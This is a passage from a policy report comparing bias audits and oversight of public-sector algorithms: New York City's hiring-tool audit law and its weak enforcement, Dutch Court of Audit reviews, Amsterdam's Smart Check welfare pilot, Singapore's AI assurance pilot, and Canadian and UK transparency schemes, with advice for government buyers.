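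Small groups make the ratio unstable. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the rules forbid auditors from guessing. The audit must report how many people are missing but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose the tool advances 80 of 200 men and 72 of 200 women, and another 50 applicants haven't given their sex:

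| Assumption about the 50 | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the rules require | 36% | 0.90 |
| All are women, and none advanced | 28.8% | 0.72 |
| All are women, and all advanced | 48.8% | 1.22 |

The two extremes are unlikely, but a reader who sees only the 0.90 doesn't know how much the missing data could change it.

### What employers published

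Few employers posted audits at first. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reported finding five companies' results by September 2023. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the first six months. Another early search found 13 audit reports. Its researchers coined the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit doesn't use a covered tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law.

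The fullest study is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). DCWP kept no public collection of the audits, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. They put the results into a dataset and checked every entry against the original report. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which wants stronger rules on hiring software, but the team published its data and code so others could check the work.

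Researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, although much of it may fall outside the law's scope.

The published results were not uniformly flattering. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.80. But the reports had serious problems:

- In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require.
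- In 86%, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.
- In 83%, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Several audits lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for.

Where audits gave the number of missing applicants, the researchers calculated ranges like the one in the table above. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure would be 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminated.

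The source of the data was another problem. About three-quarters of the reports used records from real hiring. But auditors can pool records from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. One audit used scores from a random-number generator, so its ratios don't measure how the tool treats people.

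Some companies still made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". An auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told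 to complain to the employer. Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools over the two years reviewed.

DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving auditors' independence, data, methods and public posting. Nobody has ruled on these, but the gap is hard to explain by differences of opinion alone. DCWP had an enforcement workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither.

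The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review couldn't find employers that had ignored the law altogether, which is probably the more serious violation.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But an applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software rejected them, so two complaints are very weak evidence that employers are complying.

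DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

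### DCWP in 2026

DCWP has since become a more aggressive regulator. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May, he told the city council that the department had 409 staff and approval for 561, its highest number ever (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and advises companies to list their hiring tools. In the fall, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

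It isn't clear that any of this has extended to Local Law 144. Levine's testimony listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and a used-car dealer, among others, but did not mention the hiring law. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with an online complaint portal.

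### Why the results were weak

Employers' freedom to decide whether they are covered probably explains much of the shortage of audits. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's opinion 40% and experience 20%, the tool is exempt because its score doesn't outweigh every other criterion. Some employers also stopped using such tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Nobody knows how many, so it is impossible to say how much of the shortage is evasion.

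Employers risked little by ignoring the law because enforcement was weak. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe more than $500,000 in fines, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily more useful ones. Even an employer that follows every rule can publish a ratio based on the wrong threshold and other companies' applicants. The narrow metric is a separate fault that only a change in the rules could fix.

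The effect of auditors' dependence on their clients is harder to assess. In interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, auditors described difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that the law left room for cherry-picking. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. All this gives clients room to influence the result. But unlike in the Gujarat experiment, nobody has compared these auditors with ones the client didn't choose, so the size of the effect is unknown.

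### The case for the law

The law's defenders can point out that before 2023 applicants had almost no public information about these tools. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents the law as an example of a city acting without broad national legislation. The law's standard calculation made it possible for outsiders to compare audits, and more than half of the published audits included at least one figure that an employer would prefer not to publicize. If some employers dropped tools they couldn't defend, applicants may have benefited even where no audit was published.

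There is also a reasonable argument against attaching a penalty to the ratio, since a group of 17 applicants can fall below the four-fifths mark by chance. Leaving the legal judgment to discrimination law avoids punishing employers for random variation. The rules are also a minimum, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the law that add reviews of governance and risk.

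Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the council that DCWP had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. This is a good defense of the staff, but a weaker defense of the decision not to consult the technology office.

### What a public buyer can use

A government buying a screening tool can avoid some of New York's problems. It can make an audit a condition of sale, so the vendor can't decide whether the requirement applies. It also has its own case files, so it doesn't have to wait for complaints. The low number of audits in New York is therefore weak evidence of how vendors would respond to a contract requirement.

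Agencies can still exempt themselves. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors flagged the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI use. A central office could compare those reports with purchasing records.

The problems with the audits themselves apply more directly to buyers. A buyer that receives a bias audit should ask for the number of people in each group, the number with missing data, and the range of ratios consistent with those numbers. These figures should cover the buyer's own cases and use the threshold its staff will use. Somebody with technical knowledge should then recalculate a few of the ratios, because DCWP's staff missed problems in reports that were already public. The buyer should also keep dated copies, because Gerchick and colleagues found new audits posted over old ones at the same web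 address.

The impact ratio can mislead outside hiring. Being selected for a job is usually good for the applicant, but being selected by other kinds of tools can be harmful. Suppose a benefits tool flags 5% of one group for investigation and 10% of another. A vendor could report the share of each group that it didn't flag, 95% and 90%, for a ratio of 0.95, which suggests little disparity. But people in the second group are twice as likely to face an investigation.

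## Audits and pilots run by public bodies

New York left its hiring audits to employers and the auditors they paid. Elsewhere, public bodies have examined AI systems themselves, organized trials of outside testers, or required departments to publish which AI systems they use. The Dutch national auditor probably has the longest record, and readers can use its reports to follow one system for years after an unfavorable audit.

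### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit is an independent body that checks how the national government spends money and carries out policy. In 2021 it wrote a framework of basic requirements for algorithms, because the government had none. A year later it used the framework to examine nine government algorithms. Three met all the requirements and six did not, according to its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

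Most of the nine apply fixed rules or compare records, so many people wouldn't call them AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) names them:

| User | What the algorithm does | Met the requirements? | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Yes | |
| Fine collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Yes | |
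| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Yes | |
| Enterprise agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 business support | No | Unclear who could access or change the system |
| Tax authority's benefits department | Awards housing benefit | No | The same |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | No | The same |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | No | No check for bias |
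| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | No | No agreement with the supplier about who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photographs | No | The office couldn't verify the software's results |

*Algoritmes getoetst*, the full Dutch report by the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer), explains how the auditors reached these verdicts. They asked each organization to show, with documents, how it limited every risk in the framework. They also held interviews and could usually inspect the model. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the organization could respond before the rating became final. An ineffective safeguard counted as a high remaining risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced that risk. A high remaining risk on one important element was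 enough for a failing verdict.

The Court fixed this pass mark in advance, but its framework contains no numbers. Auditors check whether an organization uses performance measures and monitors results, but the framework doesn't specify how good the results must be. The auditors could therefore establish that an agency had never checked for bias, but not whether its algorithm was biased. The Court acknowledged that, because most of the organizations did no such checks, it couldn't rule out that some of the algorithms treated certain groups unfairly.

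An algorithm can also pass an audit without anyone knowing how often its results are correct. The Dutch Benefits Intelligence Agency's algorithm compares government files and alerts municipalities when a welfare payment may be wrong. Members of parliament later asked how often those alerts were right. The government replied that it had no figures on how often municipalities followed up an alert or whether the alerts were correct, according to *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of questions and answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The driver testing office, by contrast, regularly checks a sample of its algorithm's decisions, and the government said these checks had found no faults.

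All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. This fits the case for readable models, but three is a small sample, and the agencies using these algorithms may also have been better run.

The passport software is the most useful case for buyers. The identity data office had outsourced the software's development and maintenance under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. As a result, the office didn't know which features of a photograph the software used or whether it still worked as intended. The Court worried that the software might reject photographs of some groups more often than others. The government replied that the software checks only the size and position of the head, and that an official makes the final decision.

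The office could have started testing this without the supplier. The passport systems keep each photograph for 16 years, along with the official's reason for accepting one that the software had advised against. The office could have compared how often officials overruled the software for different groups, which would have given it some evidence of bias.

### What the verdicts changed

All six algorithms stayed in use at first. In response to the published verdict, the state secretary for digitalization asked the ministries whether it was responsible to keep using them while their users fixed the problems. The ministries' own chief information officers and privacy officers judged that it was, and the state secretary accepted their assessments.

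Some of the organizations disputed the findings. The police pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of their safeguards as fully effective, and said they had most of the others too but hadn't documented them well enough. The migration directorate asked how a simple search tool could be biased. According to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the government also objected that the Court had tested the police against general privacy law instead of the law on police data, and that nobody could predict the result under the correct law. That objection is reasonable for the privacy scores, but it doesn't explain the missing check for bias. The Court called the responses from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

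The police system, CAS, divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 meters, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. CAS then estimated the chance of a given crime in each square from recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby. The police began using it in October 2015 and phased it out from December 1, 2025, three and a half years after it failed the audit.

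A newspaper then reported that the police had quietly dropped CAS, and a member of parliament asked why. The justice minister, Van Weel (2026), replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. An internal review had found that the criteria set for CAS no longer met current standards, and the police decided that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth.

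The minister's letter doesn't mention the Court's verdict. The audit may have contributed to the police dropping CAS by encouraging them to review their algorithms more strictly, but those reviews started only about two years later, and the police might have dropped CAS anyway.

The Court also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. The Social Insurance Bank had tested a tool that looked for misuse of personal care budgets, with promising results. The health minister stopped the trial because national use would have required a change in the law. Staff then had to do more of the work by hand and received fewer warnings of misuse.

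### Later Dutch audits

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations about their AI. Its report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), reports that the organizations were using or had used 433 systems, 167 of which were still experiments. The organizations said they had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the systems were performing as expected, in some cases because they had set no goals. Only 5% of the systems, about 22, appeared in the public register.

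The organizations reported these figures themselves. They classified most of the systems as "minimal risk", and the Court noted that they had an incentive to choose a low category. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems have to meet extra requirements.

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) published its latest detailed audit of an algorithm in May 2026, as part of *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its yearly review of the justice ministry. The audit covers iTrechter, which analyzes data from police sensors such as number-plate cameras. Police write profiles of criminal behavior, and the software reports a "hit" when a passing car fits one. Officers then decide whether to act on it, though a single hit isn't enough to justify using police powers.

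The Court checked 48 risks in one highway team's use of iTrechter and found most of them fully or partly under control. A prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not done a legally required privacy assessment, and they had been planning for five years to replace the outdated software without success.

The team also didn't record what happened after each hit, so nobody can tell how many hits officers followed up, how many stops turned up a crime, or whether the profiles pick out suspicious cars better than an experienced officer would. The audit found many good procedures around the tool, but its usefulness is unknown. The same was true in 2022 of the algorithm that sends alerts about welfare payments.

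Parliament asked for more detail in June, and the Court's answers are in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The police had taken no steps against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion affects one group more than others. For about half of the profiles the Court examined, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

Another of the Court's May reviews, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), called for improvements to an algorithm that customs uses for export controls. The Court rated the government's export-control policy as only moderate, partly because of the algorithm's faults. Parliament may find such faults harder to ignore in a verdict on a minister's policy than in a separate technical report.

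### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a welfare model that would avoid the faults of earlier ones, such as Rotterdam's. The model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications for closer review. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city's stated aim was to protect vulnerable people rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

The city built Smart Check with unusual care. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, the model learned from past cases, used 15 data points and left an employee to check each selected application. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of glass-box model.

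Amsterdam asked outsiders for advice, and some objected to its plan. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, the French version of an investigation by Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, was shocked when he saw the plan in February 2023. He told the reporters that using the model on real people had "fundamental" problems that nobody could fix, as quoted by the Pulitzer Center. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, also opposed the system. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, was proud of the system and expected it to make the work more efficient and less biased.

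If someone objects to scoring welfare applicants at all, a low error rate won't change their mind. A city should therefore hear such objections before it pays for a model, while it can still decide not to build one.

The city was able to test other doubts about Smart Check. An early version gave biased results on past cases, so the city revised it. The register entry, written before the pilot ended, listed equal treatment as an advantage, citing a bias analysis with favorable results for almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality.

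The city then tried the revised model on real applications in 2023. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained, including one against women. The early version had been biased against people from migrant backgrounds, while the revised one wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

For example, suppose a model gives extra risk points to applicants who have moved often, and on old files it wrongly flags 20% of sound applications from men and 20% from women. If more of this year's female applicants have moved often, perhaps because of divorce, the same model might wrongly flag 26% of sound applications from women and still 20% of those from men. The earlier fairness result would then no longer hold.

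Chance can also produce a gap. If the pilot included 300 sound applications from each group, a difference of 6 percentage points or more would appear about 8% of the time even if the model treated both groups equally.

The city executive member responsible for the project decided to stop it. Two city council parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for an extra technical session, which officials held in March 2024 to explain the model and the evaluation. On April 17 the council agreed to end the project, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam.

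The live pilot was worth running because Amsterdam would otherwise have relied on its tests on past cases and put the model into full use, with a favorable bias analysis on the public record. Stopping was also relatively easy because Smart Check was still a pilot and caseworkers could go on reviewing applications as before.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore tried out a market for AI testing instead of auditing its own systems. In February 2025, the government agency IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the testing framework of the same name, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired organizations that already used generative AI with firms that specialize in testing it, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

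Seventeen organizations offered applications, and 16 firms tested them. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. The testers examined whole applications, including the documents and software connected to a language model, because much other testing covers only the model. Testing the whole application is right for a buyer because a model that answers general questions well may still give a benefits applicant the wrong deadline if the agency has loaded an old version of the rules.

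The main lessons were about how to test:

- Testers found it hard to narrow a general worry, such as inaccuracy, down to particular risks and tests for one application. TechNode Global reports the organizers' advice to involve experts in the subject throughout an application's life.
- Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness in real-world*.

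For both reasons, testing is more expensive than software vendors may suggest. An agency that buys an automated testing tool will still need caseworkers to decide which wrong answers could hurt an applicant.

After the pilot, the organizers drafted a voluntary starter kit for testing four risks: made-up content, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks by users. They also began recruiting a second group of participants.

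The pilot is weak evidence about how well AI applications work. Almost all of the 17 applications were already in use, so the tests could not inform the decision to launch them. Participants volunteered, and some organizations and testers chose each other, which would be a conflict of interest in an audit. The main source is the organizers' own report, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists foundations for a "viable assurance market" among the intended outcomes. A finding that outside testing wasn't worth the money would have undermined that goal.

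The lessons about method are more credible because they do little to make the industry look good. The organizers admitted that testing was difficult and that people had to do a lot of it.

Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a later method that rates an application on a five-level scale instead of passing or failing it, which gives a buyer more information. One of its case studies has links to the Singapore pilot.

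### Canada's impact assessments

Canada requires federal departments to assess automated decision systems before using them. The department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a score and one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to publish the results before the system goes into production and update them on a schedule or when the system changes.

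The impact level determines which safeguards the department needs. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, putting those safeguards in place doesn't change the level. But the questionnaire also gives points for precautions the department describes in its answers. If a project earns at least 80% of those points, 15% comes off its raw impact score, which can lower its level. Systems at level 2 or above also need a peer review, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The department chooses the reviewer, who may come from another public body, a university or a contractor.

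A department's own answers determine its project's level, and a level 1 project needs no peer review. Canadian departments therefore have a reason to rate their projects too low, similar to the one the Dutch organizations had. Having an outsider check a random sample of level 1 assessments would be a cheap way to find out whether departments do this.

Compliance was poor at first. The directive took effect in April 2019, and Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that runs the scheme. The article also reports criticism that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation.

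Many more bodies have taken part since. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, lists the employment and transportation agencies, the veterans' department and the national police, and describes several rounds of changes to the questionnaire. But there seems to be no published completion rate. Calculating one would require a count of all the systems that should have an assessment, which a list of published assessments doesn't include.

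The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, lists peer review and the timing of publication among the scheme's challenges and risks. If an assessment is published on launch day, outsiders have no chance to object beforehand.

### The UK's transparency records

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a record of how and why they use an algorithmic tool, and the government publishes it, but the standard doesn't require anyone to test the tool.

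The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) dates from early 2022, but few bodies used it until the government made it mandatory for central government in 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, later put the total at 125. An outside collection, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, contains 136 records from 73 public bodies.

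Making the records compulsory clearly helped. Departments also met a target to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by that March. However, the departments drew up the list of tools themselves, and the target left out tools they overlooked or acquired later, as well as tools used by the public bodies attached to them.

In the Dutch survey, the Court asked organizations directly which systems they used and found that only 5% of them were in the register. A similar independent count in the UK might find a much smaller gap, but until somebody does one, the true completion rate is unknown.

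Tesseract Academy criticizes the government for publishing records one at a time, which makes it hard to see patterns across departments. A buyer, for example, would benefit from being able to find every department that uses a certain vendor and ask each one how the product performed.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the government evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. Trust is a doubtful measure of success, because an accurate record of a poor tool should reduce people's trust in that tool.

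### How the cases compare

Four things affect how much an agency can learn from these examinations and whether anyone has to act on them:

| Case | Access to the system | Independence of the examiner | Pass mark fixed in advance | Power to stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch audits | Documents, interviews and usually the model | High | Yes in 2022, but without numbers | None, ministers decide |
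| Smart Check | Full, including live results | Low, because the city tested its own model, though it sought outside advice | The city planned to judge afterward whether the new method was better | Yes |
| Singapore's pilot | Depended on each organization | Mixed, because some organizations and testers chose each other | No common one | None, each organization decides |
| Canada's assessments | Full for the department, less certain for the peer reviewer | Low for the questionnaire, higher for the review | The score sets duties, not approval | The department decides |
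| UK records | No examination | None, because each body describes its own tools | No | None |

The public bodies that checked these systems rarely had both independence and the power to stop them. The Court of Audit had no stake in the nine algorithms but couldn't switch any of them off. Amsterdam could end its project because it owned it, but ownership also gave it an incentive to judge the model favorably. To its credit, it ended the project anyway. A government could combine independence and power by agreeing beforehand to suspend any system that fails an outside audit until the auditor is satisfied.

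The Court could inspect most of the models, but the passport office couldn't give it the same access to the photo software because the office had never obtained that access from its supplier. Even with full access, the auditors mostly examined procedures, which doesn't necessarily show whether a system works. Amsterdam learned more about bias by running its model on new applications than the Court could from documents.

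None of the five seems to have published a numerical limit in advance, such as a maximum difference between men and women in the rate of wrong flags. Without one, Amsterdam's council had to decide how much bias was too much after seeing the results. It chose to stop, but another council could have continued with the same results.

Published verdicts had modest effects. The six failures in 2022 led to promises to fix the algorithms and an official review of whether to keep using them, but not to an immediate stop. The clearest decision to end a project, in Amsterdam, did not result from a published verdict. Test results can also change a decision only briefly. UK police raised their facial recognition threshold in response to test results, then lowered it again a month later.

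### How the cases were chosen

The Court of Audit looked for algorithms with a large effect on people and a high risk of irresponsible use, so the failure of six out of nine doesn't show what share of all government algorithms would fail. The sample also leaves out some of the worst cases, because the Court examined only algorithms still in use. It had first selected a risk model for benefit claims, but the tax authority had stopped using it in 2020. The Dutch privacy regulator had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

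Journalists tend to investigate failures. Earlier stories had covered badly designed systems, so the Smart Check reporters tried to correct for this by choosing a city that had worked hard to be fair. But a careful project that works would probably get less attention, so one failed attempt is poor evidence that fair welfare models are impossible.

Pilots have the opposite bias, because they need volunteers and a company is unlikely to volunteer an application it expects to do badly.

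A count of canceled projects can overstate failures. In the 2024 Dutch survey, organizations said that 82 of the 141 AI systems they had ended had worked as well as expected or better. They ended some because nobody had time to develop them further. The organizations were judging their own work, but an agency that hears another government "abandoned" a product should still ask why before counting it as a failure.
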